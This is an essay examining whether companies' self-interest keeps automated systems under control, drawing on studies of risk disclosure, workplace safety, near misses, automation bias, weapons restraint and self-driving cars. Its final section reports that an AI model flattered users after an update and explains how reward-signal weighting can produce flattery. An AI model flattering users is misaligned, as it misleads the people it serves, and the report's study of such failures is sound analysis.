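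U.S. listed companies must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed in their filings. In half of the cases, no company involved had disclosed that type of risk before or after the incident. Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

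The share of system failures that went undisclosed fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. A defender of the self-interest claim could reasonably cite this as evidence that companies disclose the risks they expect to pay for, including most failures of control. But disclosing a risk doesn't necessarily mean managing it well. After most incidents whose risk type the company had already disclosed, it left the warning unchanged or revised it only in general terms.

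Allmendinger and colleagues also can't tell whether an undisclosed incident cost the company nothing or the company kept quiet about the cost. Amazon's and Apple's filings had rarely mentioned the relevant risk, perhaps because a single incident is too small to matter to a company of that size. The sample leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

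Investors may also respond to AI risk before anything goes wrong. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) examined shares in companies outside the technology industry in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Shares in the fifth of companies with the worst ratings for environmental, social and governance practices returned 2.9 percentage points less than expected, while those in the best-rated fifth returned 1.0 point more. The link between ratings and returns was stronger at companies more exposed to AI, and the ratings for privacy and data security mattered most.

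This is encouraging because it suggests that good management can pay off before an accident. But general ratings are an indirect measure of how well a company controls AI, and many other things affect share prices over two weeks. The study found a similar pattern when OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in 2023, which makes coincidence less likely. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 articles from *The Wall Street Journal* and found that investors price some kinds of AI risk but not all.

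Investors seem to punish some AI failures, most reliably when the failure threatens the company's business. Muktadir-Al-Mukit (2026) similarly found, in 44,859 news items about corporate misconduct of all kinds, that investors reacted more strongly when the news was financially important to the company, with losses of up to about $90 million. A loss of that size would be serious for a firm of Knight's size but trivial for Alphabet.

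### Whether financial pressure makes companies less safe

Companies often have to choose between safety and money they need soon. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compares the accident rates of 35 large U.S. airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their profits in the previous year. Using the previous year's profits matters because a crash can itself reduce profits.

Rose's later survey, *Fear of Flying?* (1991), found that an airline whose operating margin was five percentage points higher had about 5% fewer accidents the next year and over 15% fewer fatal accidents. The average airline in the sample had a fatal accident about once every six years, so a 15% reduction would mean roughly one fewer every 40 years. The link was strongest at small and medium-sized airlines and may not exist at the very largest, which Rose thought might have easier access to money and closer attention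 from regulators.

Correlation may be misleading here, because a badly run airline could both lose money and maintain its planes poorly. In that case, giving it more money wouldn't make it much safer. Researchers therefore look for changes in a company's finances that its managers didn't cause.

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examines how safety at U.S. mines changed with world metal prices, which an individual mine can do little to influence. When prices rose, mines became more profitable, but their injury rates and safety violations went up substantially. Stopping work to fix a hazard costs more when the metal is worth more. When a price change gave mines extra cash without making current production more valuable, injuries fell. A company can therefore become less safe when it is short of money or when its current production is unusually valuable.

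Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, similarly found that injury rates rose with debt and with unexpected drops in cash flow, and fell when companies received unexpected cash. They used several methods to separate cause from correlation. Companies with higher injury rates were also worth substantially less. If the injuries caused part of that difference in value, companies short of cash were saving on safety at their owners' expense, which is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the self-interest claim. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplaces became less safe when companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors pressed them to cut costs.

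Managers may also cut corners to reach a target, such as the earnings that stock analysts forecast for their company. Missing that forecast can hurt the company's share price. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared such forecasts with injury records from 868 U.S. companies between 2002 and 2011. Injury and illness rates were 5% to 15% higher when a company met or barely beat its forecast than when it missed or comfortably beat it. The companies that met or barely beat their forecasts had also increased workloads and made unusual cuts in discretionary spending, such as training or maintenance.

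Companies that comfortably beat their forecasts had fewer injuries. They should have had more if busy years were raising both earnings and injuries without anyone neglecting safety. Caskey and Ozel's explanation therefore seems fairly good, although their records cover everyday workplace injuries and may provide little evidence about a flaw in a complex product.

Madsen's study of 133 U.S. airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. An accident became 7% less likely for every 10% that profits were above or below the target. Airlines far below their target were therefore also relatively safe, which partly conflicts with Rose's finding. Perhaps managers stop making cuts when they have no hope of reaching the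 target.

Attention from investors can also improve safety. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed. These companies invested more in safety and were more likely to include it in their chief executives' pay contracts. Fiercer competition after deregulation also did not reverse the airlines' progress on safety. Rose's survey reports that accidents per million departures fell by 54% between the 1970s and the first half of the 1980s, and accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71%. Financial pressure seems to make companies somewhat less safe, but not to outweigh everything else that affects safety.

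### What kills people in computer-related accidents

These studies treat accidents as a single category, but the sociologist Donald MacKenzie tried to separate fatal computer-related accidents by cause in *Computer-related accidental death* (1994). He estimated that about 1,100 people worldwide had died in such accidents by the end of 1992, give or take 1,000. He attributed more than 90% of the deaths to problems in how people and computers interacted, about 4% to physical faults and about 3% to software errors. The 28 soldiers killed at Dhahran made up most of the software deaths.

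These shares are much less certain than they look, because a few disasters dominate the total. The 290 deaths on Iran Air 655 alone would make up about a quarter of it. The categories also overlap, since Dhahran and the 737 MAX crashes each combined flawed software with poor communication between builders and users. Adding all 346 deaths from the 737 MAX crashes to MacKenzie's software category would raise its share from 3% to about 26%.

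His count still makes it hard to believe that correct code is enough to keep a system under control, because a builder that checks only whether its software meets the specification would miss the causes of most of the deaths he found.

Any such count also depends on which accidents become public. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, a study of a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses, Leveson and Turner (1993) noted that fear of liability or lost business makes it difficult to find out what lies behind serious engineering mistakes. Companies acting in their own interest can therefore hide evidence that others need to avoid the same mistake. More recent databases of AI incidents also have large gaps. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) identified 20 algorithmic trading errors on regulators' websites and found none of them in four prominent databases.

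### Rare disasters and prevented accidents

Even complete records would contain little information about the worst failures. Suppose a company has an ordinary accident costing $5 million once every ten years on average, and a disaster costing $20 billion once every 10,000 years. The ordinary accidents cost it an average of $500,000 a year and the disasters $2 million, so disasters account for 80% of its expected losses. But if researchers followed 100 such companies for ten years, there would be about a 90% chance that none of them had a disaster. The researchers could then estimate the incentive to prevent ordinary accidents quite well, but their data would leave out most of the companies' expected losses.

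These statistics, like the case studies, leave out accidents that companies prevented. Event studies cover only cases in which the fear of losses was not enough to prevent an accident. If that fear prevented every accident, there would be none to study. A small fall in share price can also understate the financial penalty, because investors may have expected some accidents and already paid less for the shares.

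## Experiments on near misses and on supervising automation

Organizations that field automated systems often assume that a system with no accidents so far is safe, and that a person watching it will catch its mistakes. NASA made the first assumption about debris strikes before it lost *Columbia*, and the Army and Boeing made the second. Accident records are a poor test of either assumption, whereas in an experiment researchers can set the risk and plant the errors themselves.

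### Judging a near miss

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants, including students and NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, to failure, or to a near miss that only luck had kept from being a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating of the manager who failed.

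This is a problem for the self-interest claim because a company that judges managers by results will reward a manager who got lucky, and that manager may then take the same risk again.

In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley had participants choose between a safer and a riskier option. Everyone received data on past failures, and some also received a paragraph about near misses. Those who read about the near misses tended to choose the riskier option.

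That choice isn't obviously a mistake, because a near miss is evidence both that the hazard is more common and that it is less deadly than people thought. Suppose a manager thinks the chance that debris hits a spacecraft on a given flight is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, and thinks the same about the chance that a hit is fatal. Her average estimate of each is 30%, so she puts the risk per flight at 9%. On the next flight, debris hits the craft and does no harm. She should now think that hits are less deadly (24%) but more common (43%), which raises the risk per flight to 10.5%. If she considers only the harmless outcome, she will lower her estimate from 9% to 7.3%.

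The participants don't seem to have made this kind of calculation at all. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses made people feel safer without necessarily changing their estimate of how likely a failure was. If so, giving managers a more accurate estimate may help less than one would hope.

How people interpret a near miss depends partly on how it is described. Dillon's *Close encounters* distinguishes "resilient" near misses, seen as disasters avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, seen as disasters that almost happened. If a row of trees stops a mudslide just short of a house, the owner may conclude that the house is in a safe place or that only the trees saved it. People who see a near miss as resilient are less likely to prepare for the next hazard. Pointing out the harm the event could have caused makes them more likely to prepare.

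Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) studied reactions to storms and floods in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. Newswise reported that professional risk experts, like the public, became less cautious after a near miss.

People who write reports about automation face the same choice of description. After the 1991 Gulf War, an officer could have written that Patriot had misidentified friendly aircraft but shot none down, or that it had nearly killed allied pilots. Both descriptions fit the anecdotal reports, but the second would probably have made commanders more careful with automatic mode.

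Leaders and personality also affect whether people see a near miss as a warning. Research at NASA found that people recognized more near misses when leaders emphasized safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the project's importance, according to ScienceBlog's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* surveyed 298 people online and found that some are generally more inclined than others to see near misses as reassuring. An organization's response to a warning may therefore depend on who reads it.

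### When organizations do learn from near misses

Near misses don't always make people complacent. Dillon cites Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's study of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. This false alarm only slightly influenced whether they evacuated for Hurricane Fran later that year.

Airlines also learn from some of their near misses. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied U.S. airline data from 1990 to 2007. According to Georgetown McDonough School of Business' *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, they found that airlines learned from a near miss if it belonged to a recognized category that people knew had caused accidents.

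This supports the weak version of the self-interest claim, since airlines were improving before anyone got hurt. But the first near misses with a new automated system will usually meet neither condition. Before the Lion Air crash, no airline had a category for software that pushes the nose down because of one bad sensor.

Even good data on near misses can be hard to interpret. In one month, a monitoring system at four American airports recorded the times when two aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision on the ground. Atlanta had the most, with 21, while Memphis had five. But Memphis had far less traffic, so its rate was about 30 per 100,000 aircraft interactions, compared with eight in Atlanta. No two aircraft collided on a taxiway at any of the four airports that month. Managers at either airport could take the lack of collisions as evidence that their controllers are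 skilled at keeping aircraft close together, or worry that they have just been lucky.

### Catching a machine's mistakes

Researchers have tested the second assumption, that a supervisor will catch errors, in experiments since the 1990s. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes one in which 80 students flew a simple flight simulator for a little over an hour. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

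Skitka told the students who had the aid that it sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
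| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The results show strong automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Almost a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions. Yet on average they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was actually 94%. People's estimates of a machine's reliability are therefore a poor guide to how closely they will check it.

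The aid still improved overall performance. Students with the aid handled about 11 more of the ordinary events correctly but made about six more errors on the 12 events where it failed. The aid is worth having if all errors are equally harmful, but it does more harm than good if an error made when the aid fails is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary one. A company that looks only at average performance when deciding whether to deploy such an aid will miss this, and in a weapon or an airliner the ratio could be far higher.

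Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a more realistic simulator, according to an Aviation Today (2000) report on the published version of this research by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the cockpit display showed a false engine fire warning, virtually all of them shut down an engine. The pilots later wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

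In a separate study, some crews had equipment that automatically sensed problems, and 75% of them shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots using paper checklists. People who have relied on a highly automated aid can also have trouble when they suddenly have to go back to doing the task by hand.

People may supervise a system less carefully when it is more accurate. A review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time and its supervisor catches 60% of the errors, so 2% of its decisions are uncaught errors. The company replaces it with a system that is wrong 1% of the time and expects the rate of uncaught errors to fall to 0.4%, assuming the supervisor will still catch 60%. If the supervisor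 relaxes and catches only 10%, the rate is 0.9%. The new system is still safer than the old one, but more than twice as many errors go uncaught as the company expected.

### Training, accountability and displays

Skitka next tested several remedies on 144 students. Some worked alone and others in pairs, with both partners responsible for monitoring. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Training also varied. One group learned that they could check the aid, another that they must, and a third also learned about automation bias and the errors it causes.

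Only the training about automation bias clearly helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. They still followed more than 40% of the bad advice, and the training had no significant effect on how often they missed events that the aid failed to announce.

The result for pairs is more worrying, because many organizations add a second person as a safeguard. Across the experiment, participants missed about 31% of the unannounced events. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss an event only about 10% of the time. But Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and people working alone. The partner also had arithmetic problems to do. A partner with no other task might have helped more, but real copilots and missile crews have other work too.

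Better displays might still help, even though the "Verify" prompt failed. The prompt reminded students to check but gave them no new information and didn't make checking easier. The display changes that the Navy's reviewers proposed after the *Vincennes* shootdown would have made checking easier.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. If so, threatening supervisors with punishment won't reliably make them careful.

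### Experience with AI

Horowitz, who argued that militaries have strong reasons to field weapons that work, has also studied how well people use automated advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked briefly at a partly hidden airplane and decided whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

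According to the study's statistical model, people who knew least about AI changed their answers after 20% of the AI's suggestions, those with moderate knowledge and experience after 25%, and those with the most after 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident. The pattern is plausible, but the differences are modest. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right, so these figures show how readily people followed it, not how often following it was a mistake.

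Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, looking at the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated that the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public. Reading that the adviser had been tested extensively also made the cadets more willing to change their answers, but it had little effect on the public.

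This is encouraging evidence that future officers can use automated advice sensibly. It doesn't establish that West Point's training was the reason, because nobody assigned people to the academy at random. The cadets had also identified 77% of the airplanes correctly during practice, compared with 52% for the public, which is little better than guessing. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this difference, but the cadets may also have been more motivated or attentive.

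People can also trust machines too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* as an example, but they overstate the case by saying that Aegis had identified the plane as an airliner. It had only got the altitude right. They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than automation bias.

That 45% figure is probably far too high. The analysis covers about as many rounds as there were easy rounds with AI advice, so it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A participant isn't rejecting advice by keeping a correct answer that the AI confirmed. Distrust is still a risk, but this experiment doesn't show that it is more common than automation bias.

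### From the laboratory to a missile crew

Students in a laboratory are an imperfect substitute for missile crews, who have far more training and much more to lose. But the NASA staff, risk experts and airline pilots made much the same mistakes as amateurs, which is a reason not to assume that professionals are immune. The West Point results suggest that some groups do better.

Laboratory conditions may also make supervision look easier than it is. The automated aid in Skitka's experiment failed on 12 of 100 events, which gave students many reminders to stay alert. A real system may run for months without a serious error. Hawley's observations of Patriot crews are consistent with this concern.

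The experiments are weaker evidence about program managers, who usually have days or months to decide and can ask colleagues for advice. Managers also have budgets, deadlines and superiors, which a short experiment can't easily reproduce. Dillon and Tinsley's results make it plausible that a manager would be reassured by a near miss, but they can't show how often that reassurance determines whether a company launches a product.

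An individual's bias also doesn't explain an organization's decision by itself. Tinsley attributes the failure to learn from near misses to psychology and, in some cases, dysfunctional leadership. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military could instruct operators, through its procedures, to trust an AI system more than its accuracy justifies. An operator who then follows a bad recommendation may be obeying orders rather than showing automation bias.

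Organizations can also measure how well people supervise automation before relying on them to do it. They can plant errors in a simulator and count how many an ordinary crew catches, as Skitka did with students in the 1990s. The Army did not do this for Patriot, nor did Boeing for MCAS.

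## Cases where organizations held back or kept control

An organization that tests its supervisors, finds that they miss too many errors and cancels the system will probably never appear in an accident report. Suppose 1,000 organizations in one industry each develop a system they can't control. 950 notice the problem and hold back, and 50 go ahead. If a fifth of those 50 have a disaster, investigators write ten reports. In a second industry, only 100 organizations develop such a system, and 50 hold back while 50 go ahead. At the same disaster rate, investigators again write ten reports.

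The two sets of reports could look identical, although 95% of organizations held back in the first industry and only 50% in the second. Telling the industries apart would require counting the cancellations, which hardly anybody does. The 40 organizations in each industry that went ahead and suffered no consequences also look from outside as though they kept control.

Known examples of restraint aren't a fair sample either, because many come from armed forces or companies that want credit for being careful, including AI companies that have withheld models from release. These examples are still the best evidence for the claim that self-interest keeps automation under control.

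### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

In 1982 the U.S. Navy began arming ships with a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that could search for an enemy ship by itself. It withdrew the missile in the 1990s without firing one in combat. This looks like a good example of restraint, although the Navy's reasons were mixed.

The missile flew to the target's expected location, then followed a search pattern, looking for ships with its radar. A flight to its effective range of about 250 nautical miles took roughly half an hour. A ship moving at 30 knots could travel 15 nautical miles in that time, and another 30 if the report of its position was already an hour old. It could then be anywhere in an area of more than 6,000 square nautical miles, along with fishing boats, tankers and other warships.

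The Navy worked hard to make Tomahawk missiles hit the intended ship. According to Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a post on a naval history blog, the Navy built a network that combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction finders, and usually got them to the firing ship in under an hour. The missile could also detect the kind of radar its target carried. The Navy wanted 90% of missiles to hit the intended target, but in one simulation in the 1980s, only 17 of 139 did. Another 53 hit other enemy ships, and eight hit neutral ones.

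Doubts about whether the missile would hit the right ship were part of the reason the Navy withdrew it. Navy officials told auditors for GAO's *Cruise Missiles* (1995) that the missile was poorly suited to coastal waters crowded with warships and civilian vessels, because its radar could not pick out the intended ship. They said the same weakness had kept the Navy from using the Harpoon, a shorter-range missile, in the 1991 Gulf War. A history published by the U.S. Naval Institute also attributes the withdrawn missile's short service to the difficulty of identifying ships several hundred miles away.

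But the Navy had known about the problem for years and kept the missile at sea while it faced a large Soviet fleet. Filipoff, in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 2*, calls the official reasons ill-conceived, because a war with the Soviet Union could also have involved fighting in crowded waters such as the Baltic. After the Cold War the Navy had few enemy ships to shoot at and plenty of use for land-attack missiles, so it planned to convert the anti-ship ones, while keeping the Harpoon. According to CIMSEC's *The Politics of Naval Innovation*, advocates of the anti-ship version admitted in 1973 that they had no urgent need for it and justified it as a bargain.

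The Navy therefore seems to have given up a weapon it couldn't aim reliably once it had little to lose by doing so. This counts as restraint, but it is weak evidence of what a navy would do if it needed the weapon. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has since described a new anti-ship Tomahawk in development, with a seeker designed for targets at sea.

### Weapons the Pentagon limited or never fielded

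The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) is a better example. The U.S. military developed it after the 1991 war to hunt mobile missile launchers, which Iraq had hidden and moved between shots. According to Work, this small flying weapon could travel 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they worried that it would attack the wrong things, especially on longer or wider searches. A data link would have let a person call it off, but would also have raised its cost and given the enemy something to attack.

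This is close to what the self-interest claim predicts. The weapon worked, the military wanted what it could do, and senior officials still turned it down because they couldn't predict well enough what it would hit. However, Work gives only a short account, and he was arguing that the Pentagon can be trusted with autonomous weapons. Internal documents might show that money or rival programs also mattered. He also says the Army never fielded a missile carrying six submunitions that would each find their own armored vehicle, but he doesn't say why. Much of the history of restraint probably consists of programs canceled without a public explanation.

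The Navy kept control of another weapon by choosing where to use it. CAPTOR, fielded in 1979, was a mine anchored in deep water that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. Nobody supervised it once it was in place. But it did not respond to surface ships, civilians don't travel at that depth, and friendly submarine crews would know where the mines were. Almost anything that could set it off would be a proper target, so the designers didn't need a very sophisticated machine.

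According to Work, the United States has used autonomous weapons only in tightly limited situations. This conclusion is too generous, because his examples include Patriot. The military relaxed its limits on Patriot's automatic mode in 1991 and tightened them again only after the 2003 shootdowns.

### Kessel Run and the Kabul airlift

An organization can also keep control of a system it has fielded by correcting it quickly. In August 2021 the U.S. Air Force used planning software to schedule flights in and out of Kabul as the Taliban took over Afghanistan. The airlift carried more than 120,000 people in 17 days. An Air Force software unit called Kessel Run had built the software by releasing early versions, watching people use them and making changes.

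The airlift involved far more flights than the software could handle, and the software began to fail intermittently. *Machine Failing* describes how the team fixed it within 12 hours. Liaison officers passed on what users needed, and engineers tested each change on a separate copy of the system before installing it. Knight Capital's engineers, by contrast, made changes directly on live trading servers and multiplied the error.

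The Air Force wanted reliable planning software long before Kessel Run. It gave the job to Lockheed Martin in 2006, and a decade later that project still had little contact with users. The Air Force had the same interest in a good outcome both times, so the difference in results probably came from the method.

Ding cautions that this example covers only one mission, and that a failure would have been much less serious than a missile hitting an airliner. A plane might have taken off without a tanker to refuel it and had to land somewhere that wouldn't accept its passengers. He doubts that constant updating would suit nuclear command and control. The software also broke down under load, so the case is evidence of quick repair more than of foresight.

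### Submarines, carriers and airlines

Some organizations have kept dangerous technology under control for decades, and the U.S. submarine force may be the clearest case. In April 1963 the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a program that requires documented proof of the quality of every part that keeps the sea out. Inspectors who don't answer to the people building the submarine can refuse to let it dive.

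By the Navy's count, it lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not completed the SUBSAFE safety program. At the old rate, it would have lost about 21. Better designs must explain some of the improvement. A stronger motive can't explain it, because sailors and admirals wanted their submarines to come back just as much before 1963. Self-interest may well have made the Navy adopt the program, but the Navy did so only after 129 people died on the *Thresher*.

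The fall in carrier aircraft losses since the 1950s also followed specific changes. Angled decks let a pilot who missed the arresting wires fly off and try again, and in 1961 the Navy introduced standard procedures for every type of aircraft. Flight crews also get a great deal of practice, whereas a missile crew may wait years for a real engagement. A carrier may launch and land dozens of jets in a day, so people see small mistakes often and find out at once whether a correction worked.

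These habits don't automatically spread through a whole navy. Researchers credit the nuclear fleet's record partly to experienced operators who are free to depart from procedure when they see danger. On the *John S. McCain*, that kind of freedom made things worse, because the captain didn't understand some of the automated steering functions and routinely ran the system in a backup mode that removed built-in safeguards.

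Commercial airlines have a strong record too. From early 2009 until January 2025, no crash of a U.S. airliner killed more than one passenger. Two flights in 1974 suggest why an airline's own interest in avoiding crashes isn't enough. A United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misread an instruction and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but about six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake at the same place and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

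United had acted sensibly in its own interest and had no incentive to warn a competitor. In 1976 the government set up a confidential reporting system so that such warnings would reach everyone. NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Independent accident investigators also publish findings that an airline's lawyers might prefer to keep private.

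Slow change also helps. Airliners stay in service for decades, so a lesson from one flight can protect thousands of later ones if the airplane stays roughly the same. Nobody can divide the credit precisely between self-interest and these other causes. Self-interest probably explains why airlines use safety information once they have it, but outsiders did much of the work of collecting and sharing it.

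### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Self-driving cars allow a closer comparison, since three American companies wanted to sell much the same service.

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, when she was about 360 feet away. At the speed it was traveling, a car can stop in roughly 100 feet. But Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The software kept changing its classification of her, and each time it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path.

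Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. It had programmed a one-second delay before the car responded to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. These choices left the operator as the main protection, and she was watching a show on her phone. Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its cameras would have shown whether operators were paying attention, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB blamed the operator's inattention and Uber's inadequate safety culture.

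On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty self-driving car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but hit her. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop and had not mentioned the dragging. The state suspended Cruise's permits that month. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and that they had chosen not to point out the dragging. Disclosing it would almost certainly have cost less than withholding it. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

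Waymo's record is much better. In September 2026 the company reported that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) gives the distance as 271 million miles. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. The reduction for serious crashes was 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

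The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found a smaller but still large difference over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that Austin was an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was more skeptical, noting that crash data are harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. It is also too early to compare deaths, because at the U.S. average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three in 271 million miles.

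Waymo, the company with the best safety record, also has a large and growing business. It gave about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. This is good evidence for the weak version of the self-interest claim.

Regulation explains some of the difference between the companies, but not all of it. After Uber refused to apply for a permit in 2016, California revoked its test cars' registrations, and Uber moved cars to Arizona, which had very light rules. But Waymo was testing in the Phoenix area under the same rules, and California regulated both Cruise and Waymo.

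In 2013, when Waymo was still a project inside Google, employees tried out a feature that drove on highways while the person behind the wheel supervised. Cameras recorded some of them napping, putting on makeup and using their phones. Google dropped the feature and concentrated on cars that needed no supervisor, as Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, told reporters in 2017. It gave up a product it might have sold years earlier. Uber had similar cameras and could have learned the same thing from them.

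Waymo could wait because it had started in 2009, ahead of its competitors, and had a very rich parent company. Uber's former chief executive had called self-driving cars existential for the company, and Cruise was trying to catch up. A leading company has a lot to lose from an accident, while one that is behind may think it will lose unless it takes risks. Self-interest could therefore have made Waymo more careful and its rivals less careful. Luck probably mattered too, since a human driver started the accident that ruined Cruise.

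### Conditions that recur

Four conditions come up repeatedly in these cases, though no case clearly depended on all of them:

- **Waiting was affordable.** The Navy gave up its anti-ship Tomahawk after the Soviet fleet stopped being a threat, and Google could pay for years of research without a product.
- **The organization restricted where the system worked.** CAPTOR listened only for submarines in deep water, and Waymo has expanded city by city.
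- **People saw small failures often and could fix them.** This was true on flight decks and during the Kabul airlift.
- **Someone outside the project could stop it.** Pentagon leaders refused to field LOCAAS, and SUBSAFE inspectors can keep a submarine in port.

The 737 MAX mostly lacked these conditions, because Boeing was in a hurry and did much of the FAA's checking itself. But an outside check doesn't always restrain a company. Citigroup kept trading despite its regulator's repeated criticism. SUBSAFE's inspectors have more power, because a submarine can't dive until they are satisfied.

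## AI products released with known control problems

In April 2025, OpenAI's staff released an update to ChatGPT without needing approval from an outside inspector. They withdrew it a few days later because it flattered people too much, and the company then published a fairly frank account of its mistake. Other AI developers have published similar accounts, along with long reports on the risks of their models. These documents are better evidence about technical mistakes than about money or rivals, which companies have less reason to discuss in public.

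### Why control is harder with a trained system

An engineer who read the design of the 737 MAX's flight control software could see that it relied on one sensor. Nobody can check a large language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, in the same way, because its behavior depends on billions of numbers set by an automatic training process. Researchers can interpret some of these numbers, but not well enough to predict from them what the model will do in a new conversation.

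OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains an update. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large amount of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. The model then writes many responses, which the company scores using several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The company chooses the signals and how much each counts, but it has to test the model to find out what behavior they produce.

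Small changes to these signals can combine in unexpected ways. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. The honest reply scores higher overall until user approval has more than a third of the weight. Three changes that each moved 15% of the weight to user approval would look harmless individually, but together they would put the flattering reply ahead.

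Testing also misses rare behavior. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each had one conversation a week, the dangerous answer would appear about 5,000 times a week.

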